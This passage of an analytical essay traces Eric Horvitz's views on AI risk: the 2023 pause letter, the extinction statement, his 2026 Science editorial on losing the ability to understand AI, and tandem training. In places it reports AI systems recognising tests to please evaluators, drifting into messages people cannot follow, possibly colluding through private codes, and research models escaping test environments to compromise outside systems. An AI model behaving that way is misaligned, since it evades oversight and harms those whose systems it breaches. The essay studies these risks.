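He nevertheless said that he was "least concerned" about AI taking over and outsmarting people in a way they could not escape, which he associated with science fiction. He was perhaps most concerned about disinformation, manipulation and impersonation by "bad human actors", which were already happening. He did not repeat his two 2015 arguments, slow progress and computational complexity. The closest he came to a new one was to say that people will always be very different from the systems they create, however smart those become.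 Even if that is true, the difference would not necessarily make the systems easy to stop.

### The call for a six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute and dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. They believed that developers were in an "out-of-control race" to build minds that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". This came close to denying Horvitz's 2015 prediction, since they held that developers were not taking enough care. They cited *Sparks* as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans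 at general tasks.

Horvitz almost certainly did not sign the FLI letter. He is not on FLI's 5 May list of prominent signatories, by which time 27,565 people had signed, and he told Mathews in April that he would prefer something else. Some of his close colleagues did sign, including his 2009 co-chair Bart Selman, Stuart Russell, and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who later led AI100's standing committee.

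Horvitz said he respected the signatories and liked the letter as an expression of anxiety about the speed of AI, but he found its proposal "very ill-defined" because it did not make clear which activities should stop, why, or what would be lost. He was not sure a pause was feasible, and thought six months would not mean much. He wanted to "jump in, as opposed to pause", with more research, more guidance and even regulation.

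FLI had already answered most of these objections in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It proposed to define the pause by the total computation used to train a model, which most researchers regarded as a good proxy for the model's power. Governments or companies could set a threshold, and only a handful of developers would be near it. This answers most of the complaint about definition. FLI agreed that the necessary measures would take longer than six months, but hoped that companies would use the time to coordinate and that the pause would help build political support for the remaining measures.

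On feasibility, they suggested that the laboratories might like to stop but felt pressure to keep up with competitors. A company that pauses alone loses ground, but a public pause by all of them avoids this. They cited the biologists' moratorium around the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Horvitz and Selman had declined to press that comparison in 2009 because AI was advancing gradually, which was no longer true by 2023.

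No pause followed. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) noted in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. This bore out Horvitz's doubt that a pause was feasible, at least a voluntary one. But Microsoft was one of the companies the appeal was aimed at, so Horvitz, as a Microsoft executive, was partly describing his own employer's choice when he doubted that companies would stop.

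The harder disagreement is over research. Horvitz said he would prefer "more knowledge, and even an acceleration of research and development" to a pause. This doesn't distinguish between studying how existing models behave and building more powerful ones. The signatories asked for a pause only on building models more powerful than GPT-4, and they wanted researchers to put more effort into making current systems interpretable and safe. Horvitz conceded to Mathews that nobody yet understood everything happening inside these models, which is a reason to study them but not obviously a reason to train larger ones in the meantime.

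There is a defence of his position, although he did not spell it out. *Sparks* describes abilities that its authors did not expect from earlier models. If new abilities keep appearing as models grow, studying GPT-4 may tell researchers rather little about its successors, and they will have to build those to learn about them. The trouble is that the same surprises support the signatories too. A developer who cannot predict what the next model will be able to do also cannot be sure that it will be safe to build. Which consideration wins depends on how bad the worst surprise could be, and on this Horvitz was much more relaxed than they were. (In 2026 he and Robert West would warn that the opportunity to understand AI was narrowing.)

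He did sign a milder letter that spring. Nineteen past, present and incoming presidents of AAAI, including Horvitz, Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Selman, who signed both letters, offered "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field". They raised concerns about errors, bias, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. They asked governments to fund research on large models, encourage good risk assessment, regulate applications "insightfully" and stop criminal uses, and they asked companies to give university researchers access to their models. They did not mention a pause, extinction or loss of control, apart from a general reference to studying AI's longer-term effects.

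### The statement on extinction

Horvitz published his essay on human flourishing on 29 May 2023, as the introduction to a collection, the AI Anthology. He wrote that GPT-4 had left him "awestruck" and that the jump from its predecessor felt like a "phase transition", a physics term for an abrupt change such as water turning to ice. He had given twenty experts early access to the model and asked them how it and its successors might contribute to human flourishing, and how society could best guide the technology. He worried about malicious users, jobs, credit for artists, and how people would feel once they were no longer the unrivalled source of intellectual and creative work. He also mentioned unintended consequences and "unknown futures that we cannot yet envision", but not extinction.

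A day later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Horvitz signed it under his Microsoft title. Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, Bill Gates, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

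Horvitz's being least concerned about an AI takeover in April was, strictly speaking, consistent with his signing the statement in May. The signatories did not say how likely extinction was, and a small chance of a very large loss can still deserve priority. For illustration, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to eight million deaths on average. The signatories also did not say how extinction would happen. Somebody might use AI to design a disease, which would fit Horvitz's concern about human misuse better than a machine that outsmarts everyone.

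Signing the statement was still a real step for Horvitz, who had ranked near-term risks above loss of control in 2015, writing with Dietterich, and now ranked extinction from AI beside nuclear war. The center published no explanations from individual signatories, so it is hard to tell whether he had come to think the danger more likely or only wanted others to take it more seriously.

The May statement was also much easier for an executive to sign than the March letter, because it made no specific request, while the letter asked the leading laboratories to pause some of their work for six months. The New York Times article *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* observed that the March letter had few signatures from those laboratories.

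### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics rejected both appeals. In March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported the accusation that FLI put imagined apocalypses before more immediate concerns. The pause letter cited work by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. After the May statement, Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported, Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the network that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films. Fortune's writer feared that the statement would feed a moral panic, and moral panics rarely produce good policy.

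Horvitz agreed with part of this, since he too put present harms first in April. But he attributed them mainly to bad actors who misuse AI, whereas Bender blamed the companies that sell it and the people who work for them. On her account, Horvitz's employer is part of the problem, and better defences against outsiders would not fix it.

The separate claim of distraction depends on attention being scarce. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) later argued that extreme risks may be real, but that researchers have limited resources and should deal with the more urgent harms first. This is a fair argument about researchers' time but a weaker one about policy, because many of the same measures help with both extreme risks and urgent harms. The March signatories, for example, wanted systems that certify where a picture or video came from. Horvitz had been promoting such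 systems since 2019, after he showed some deepfakes to Tony Hall, then head of the BBC. The signatories also asked for liability for harm caused by AI and for independent audits, which would matter whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

### "Now, Later, and Lasting"

A year later, Horvitz and three leaders of AI100 argued in *Now, Later, and Lasting* that the field should stop choosing between short-term and long-term risks, and they made ten recommendations (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). Conitzer had signed the pause letter. Another co-author, Peter Stone, was the lead author of AI100's 2016 report, which had doubted that superhuman robots were possible.

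Two of the ten recommendations are mainly about the long term. The ninth, "Deep Currents", covers gradual effects on psychology and culture, such as overreliance on AI, dependence on artificial companions and changes in how people see themselves. The tenth, "Catastrophic Outcomes", gives as examples fast-spreading pathogens designed with AI, and developments that leave people unable to do without AI systems or to regain control of them. Growing dependence on AI resembles the slow route to loss of control in Horvitz's 2014 memo. The authors wanted researchers to simulate such disasters, test defences against them and build in failsafes. The first recommendation, on scientific foundations, calls for research into sudden jumps in ability and into how people can oversee AI.

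Several of the recommendations require governments to act:

- Write rules that give developers reasons to report new and unexpected capabilities and to deal with them.
- Investigate new laws, and ways of enforcing them, against AI-driven disinformation and impersonation, while protecting civil liberties.
- Negotiate on AI safety with every country, including authoritarian ones, and agree on uses of AI to prohibit because they endanger human rights.
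- Pass laws that stop developers from deploying powerful AI systems that fail to meet "standards of due diligence".

The last of these goes further than Horvitz did in his interview with Mathews, when he thought it healthiest to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, such as those responsible for road safety and workplace discrimination. That approach suits a biased hiring program, but no agency is responsible for an AI system that people cannot stop. A legal bar on deployment applies to such a system whatever its use.

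The proposed due diligence would not have stopped the training runs that worried the March signatories, since it applies only once a developer wants to release the result. Horvitz and colleagues called their proposals high-level and broad, and did not specify what due diligence would consist of or who would decide whether a company had done it.

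## His warnings since 2024 that people are losing the ability to understand AI

It is hard to say what due diligence on an AI system should involve without some understanding of how the system works. In June 2024, Horvitz wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI*, an essay for a book on AI and science, that the capabilities of neural networks were "emerging faster than our understanding of their underlying principles". Neural networks, the technology behind GPT-4, learn from examples instead of following rules that people have written.

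Horvitz contrasted neural networks with the AI he had helped to build early in his career. Those systems used probability theory and utility theory, which compares actions by how likely and how desirable their outcomes are. They could give a doctor a well-justified diagnosis because their designers had chosen the principles they worked on. Researchers have no such principles to start from with neural networks, so they study them by experiment, much as neuroscientists study nervous systems. Horvitz had himself left brain research for computer science as a student. He found the mystery exciting as well as worrying, and he hoped that within a decade researchers would connect the behaviour of these networks to established theories of inference.

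The essay does not mention extinction or loss of control. Horvitz listed more familiar risks, such as those to privacy and biosecurity, and added that AI might subtly affect people's dignity and agency.

### The MIT talk and the Paraphrase Project

He also discussed human agency in a talk at MIT on 29 October 2025. He worried that AI was disempowering people, according to *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils*, a report in the student newspaper The Tech. He gave the example of essay writing, where a tool that suggests changes to a draft leaves the writer in charge but one that produces the whole essay does not. He also argued that current AI systems could not accurately infer people's preferences or make decisions for them.

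In the same talk, Horvitz described a biosecurity test in which his team used AI to generate variants of a toxin, and a biotech company's screening system marked them as safe. A government official told the team that this might be "the first zero-day for AI and biosecurity" and advised them not to distribute their paper. (A zero-day is a security flaw that attackers could exploit before defenders have had time to fix it.) The team withheld the paper for a while. Horvitz now lists the work, under the name Paraphrase Project, among his publications in Science.

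The project gives some support to his long-standing concern about misuse, which in 2023 had mostly been about disinformation and impersonation. It also follows the 2009 panel's advice on malicious software, which was to look for weaknesses before criminals do. But fooling a screening system is only one step towards causing harm, and someone would have to intend that harm, whereas Horvitz's next warning was about a risk that doesn't require bad intentions.

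### "A Narrowing Window to Understand AI"

Horvitz published the warning in a June 2026 editorial in *Science* with Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss technical university EPFL. They feared that people would come to depend on systems that "we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). This is close to a definition of loss of control, and it resembles the slow, insidious route in Horvitz's 2014 memo much more than a machine that suddenly outsmarts everyone.

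Horvitz and West think even a partial understanding of AI is useful, and they do not ask people to understand every line of code or every parameter (an adjustable number inside a model). TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their view that partial understanding is especially useful if it reveals a risk before the technology is too deeply embedded to change. This is why they describe a limited window of time. Their warning sounds much more urgent than what Horvitz and colleagues wrote in April 2024, that the next several decades might be a turning point for humanity.

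The first way the window could close is through AI systems that design other AI systems. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers use an AI system to design or refine another one.
2. They keep the changes that improve performance, whether or not anybody knows why those changes work.
3. The improved system helps to design its successor, and the unexplained changes accumulate.
4. People can still measure what the newest system does, but they can explain less and less of how it does it.

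Horvitz and West call the result operational opacity. They write that these cycles can outpace human understanding and "unfold in high-dimensional spaces that resist intuition". A model may have billions of parameters, each counting as a dimension, and nobody can picture what happens when they all change at once.

The second step is not new, because human engineers also keep changes they can't explain. AI systems that do design work make such changes faster. They also remove a source of information, because colleagues can at least ask a person the reason for a design choice. To restore some of this information, Horvitz and West propose that systems that contribute to their own development should also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine.

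Their second concern is communication among AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. If developers reward a large group of cooperating agents only for finishing the job, nothing keeps the agents' messages in ordinary language. The messages may drift towards shorthand or patterns of reasoning that work well for the agents but mean little to people. Horvitz and West call this interactional opacity. They want researchers to study such groups closely and to encourage forms of communication that people can follow.

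A simpler case provides some evidence for that pressure. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without any reward for being readable. Its developers reported "poor readability and language mixing". But that was one model working through problems by itself. A group of agents that have to understand one another might drift less from language people can read, or might drift away from it together.

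The third concern is an imbalance of knowledge. An agent that stays with someone for months or years can learn a great deal from their conversations, including what they fear and how much they need to belong, while the person may learn very little about the agent. According to Qianlong's *《科学》杂志刊发社论称：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (2026), a Chinese press report on the editorial, Horvitz and West think the agent's answers may increasingly match what people expect instead of what is true, and people may gradually lose their curiosity and scepticism. Pettersen reports that they are particularly concerned about systems that developers optimise for engagement or approval.

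This is compatible with Horvitz's claim at MIT less than eight months earlier that AI could not accurately infer people's preferences, although the two seem to conflict. At MIT he was talking about current systems, while the third concern is about agents with a long record of one person's behaviour. The imbalance is also relative, so it could exist even if an AI understood its user only crudely, provided the user understood almost nothing about the AI.

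Two further problems make the others harder to notice. The first is that models are getting better at recognising tests and could respond with the answers their evaluators want. Horvitz and West therefore want evaluators to supplement standard benchmarks with tests that look more like real use. The second is "the possibility that we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Pettersen cites research from 2025 in which people who were very confident in AI tools put less critical effort into their work, though the same tools could support reflection in other conditions. If such confidence spreads, people could stop overseeing systems they are still able to understand.

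In discussing remedies, Qianlong says that monitoring what AI systems do is not enough, and that people also have to notice how the systems are changing people's goals and judgement. I. J. Good's machine had to be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and Horvitz and West add, in effect, that people have to want to know.

### Tandem training

Horvitz and West had already worked on a technical remedy, tandem training for language models, which they introduced with Ashton Anderson and Ece Kamar in October 2025. It adapts a method that Anderson and other researchers had tried in chess. In tandem training, a strong model's work counts as intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker one can take over partway through without ruining the solution.

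West and colleagues give the example of proving a formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers. A powerful model might begin by defining a generating function, which is correct but hard for many readers to follow. A proof by induction, which checks the first case and then shows that each case leads to the next, is easier to pick up and continue.

In training, the strong model is the "senior" and the weak one the "junior". They write each solution together, with a coin toss deciding which of them writes each word. If the final answer is right, the training algorithm adjusts the senior, but not the junior, to make that solution more likely. A senior that writes things the junior can't follow tends to end up with wrong answers, so training favors simpler writing without anyone having to define "simpler" in advance.

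The researchers tested this on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, using small models from the Llama 2 family. The senior model had learned to put its calculations in double angle brackets and the junior had not, so the researchers had one clear piece of jargon to look for.

| | Answers with the bracket notation | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior before tandem training | 99% | 39% |
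| Senior after 20 training updates | 0% | 33% |
| Junior | not part of its usual style | 24% |

When the researchers trained the senior alone with the same algorithm, the brackets stayed at 99%, so the junior's participation caused the change. Accuracy also fell when the senior trained alone, from 40% to 34%, which suggests that much of the loss came from the simple algorithm. A refined version avoided most of that loss. In other tests the junior wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the English-speaking senior switched to the junior's language within 50 to 80 updates.

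The results are encouraging but don't establish much about understanding. In the main experiments the algorithm rewarded the senior for the whole shared solution, including the junior's words, so the senior may partly have learned to imitate the junior. The refined version gave the junior's words less weight and the brackets still disappeared, which makes imitation a less likely explanation. But dropping a notation is much easier than making an advanced argument accessible. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the method to the long chains of reasoning that modern models produce, which the earlier work had not covered.

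Tandem training rewards text that a weaker model can continue, so the senior model could write a clear solution that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. West and colleagues warn that the method could also make reasoning more persuasive in undesirable contexts or help AI systems collude. They recommend audits and other checks, especially if developers train both models, because the two might develop a private code.

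### How well does the thesis hold up?

Some researchers hope to get around the problem of misleading text through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and notes that Google DeepMind had just given lower priority to its leading method. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that one can criticise particular techniques but has very little room to say that interpretability itself is not helpful. Horvitz and West could accept both points. If the existing techniques are poor but the goal is worthwhile, that is a reason to work on better techniques while the systems are comparatively simple.

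The text models write can also be hard to use. West and colleagues cite research in which chains of reasoning often became less reliable and less interpretable as they grew longer and more complex. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites newer evaluations showing that a model can reason well and still produce text of little use to weaker models. These findings support the general worry about intelligibility, but they don't show whether groups of agents are drifting away from human language.

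The concern about AI systems designing other AI systems depends on AI's performance improving faster than people's understanding of it. AI research assistants could in principle speed up both, but they will probably do more for performance, because performance on a well-specified task is easy to score and nobody has a good way to score how well people understand a model.

Another, more ordinary obstacle for outsiders is that much of the information about advanced models never leaves the companies that build them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in Science, Holz cites test results for unreleased models as an example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got beyond their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems, but nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified this.

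*The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, goes further and argues that only one of three kinds of opacity is technical. Its example is the insurer UnitedHealth, which fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about its nH Predict system, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. Better interpretability research would not have given anyone access to those documents. The three trends that Horvitz and West analyse mostly concern the technology, and companies such as Microsoft could reduce non-technical opacity by publishing more.

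The philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that opaque AI is a new kind of problem. His argument in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) is relevant to the editorial, though he does not discuss it. He argues that governments have long depended on processes that no single official can follow, and have built up audits, courts and professional bodies to manage their own ignorance. He thinks language models intensify this old problem. A reader, Kenny Easwaran, added that relying on a language model is a lot like relying on a human expert.

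That is a useful correction to the idea that people must understand a system to govern it. But Schliesser also points out that AI makes disasters harder to investigate. After a plane crash, investigators can work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder, and the next plane is safer. When a language model contributes to a disaster, they may never learn which instructions or internal states were responsible. Another reader pointed out that a ruler can at least send an auditor to ask a bureaucracy what happened. In keeping with this approach, Pettersen, who is sympathetic to the editorial, suggests that people should be able to find out what a system optimises, what information it cannot access, and who is responsible if it causes harm.

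The remedies that TechRadar and Qianlong report do not include slowing AI development, although that is an obvious response if AI is developing faster than people can understand it. The list of works on Horvitz's website has no title about the 2026 calls to slow frontier development.

### What this means for his doubts about an intelligence explosion

The 2009 panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion because it saw no project under way that could lead to self-improving systems. That reason no longer holds. Horvitz and West write that "AI systems are now designed and refined by AI systems through recursive cycles".

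The argument he made with Dietterich in 2015, that computational complexity stands in the way of an intelligence explosion, holds up better, because AI systems could refine one another and still gain less from each round. Such an explosion requires AI's contribution to research to grow faster than the difficulty of the research through many rounds. Suppose a new model doubles the amount of research a company can do in a month. If the next improvement takes three times as much research as the last, it will take one and a half times as long to arrive. If it takes only one and a half times as much research, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time.

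Horvitz and West's warning applies even if AI progress levels off well short of an explosion. If people's understanding of AI levels off sooner, they could still be left relying on systems they don't understand.
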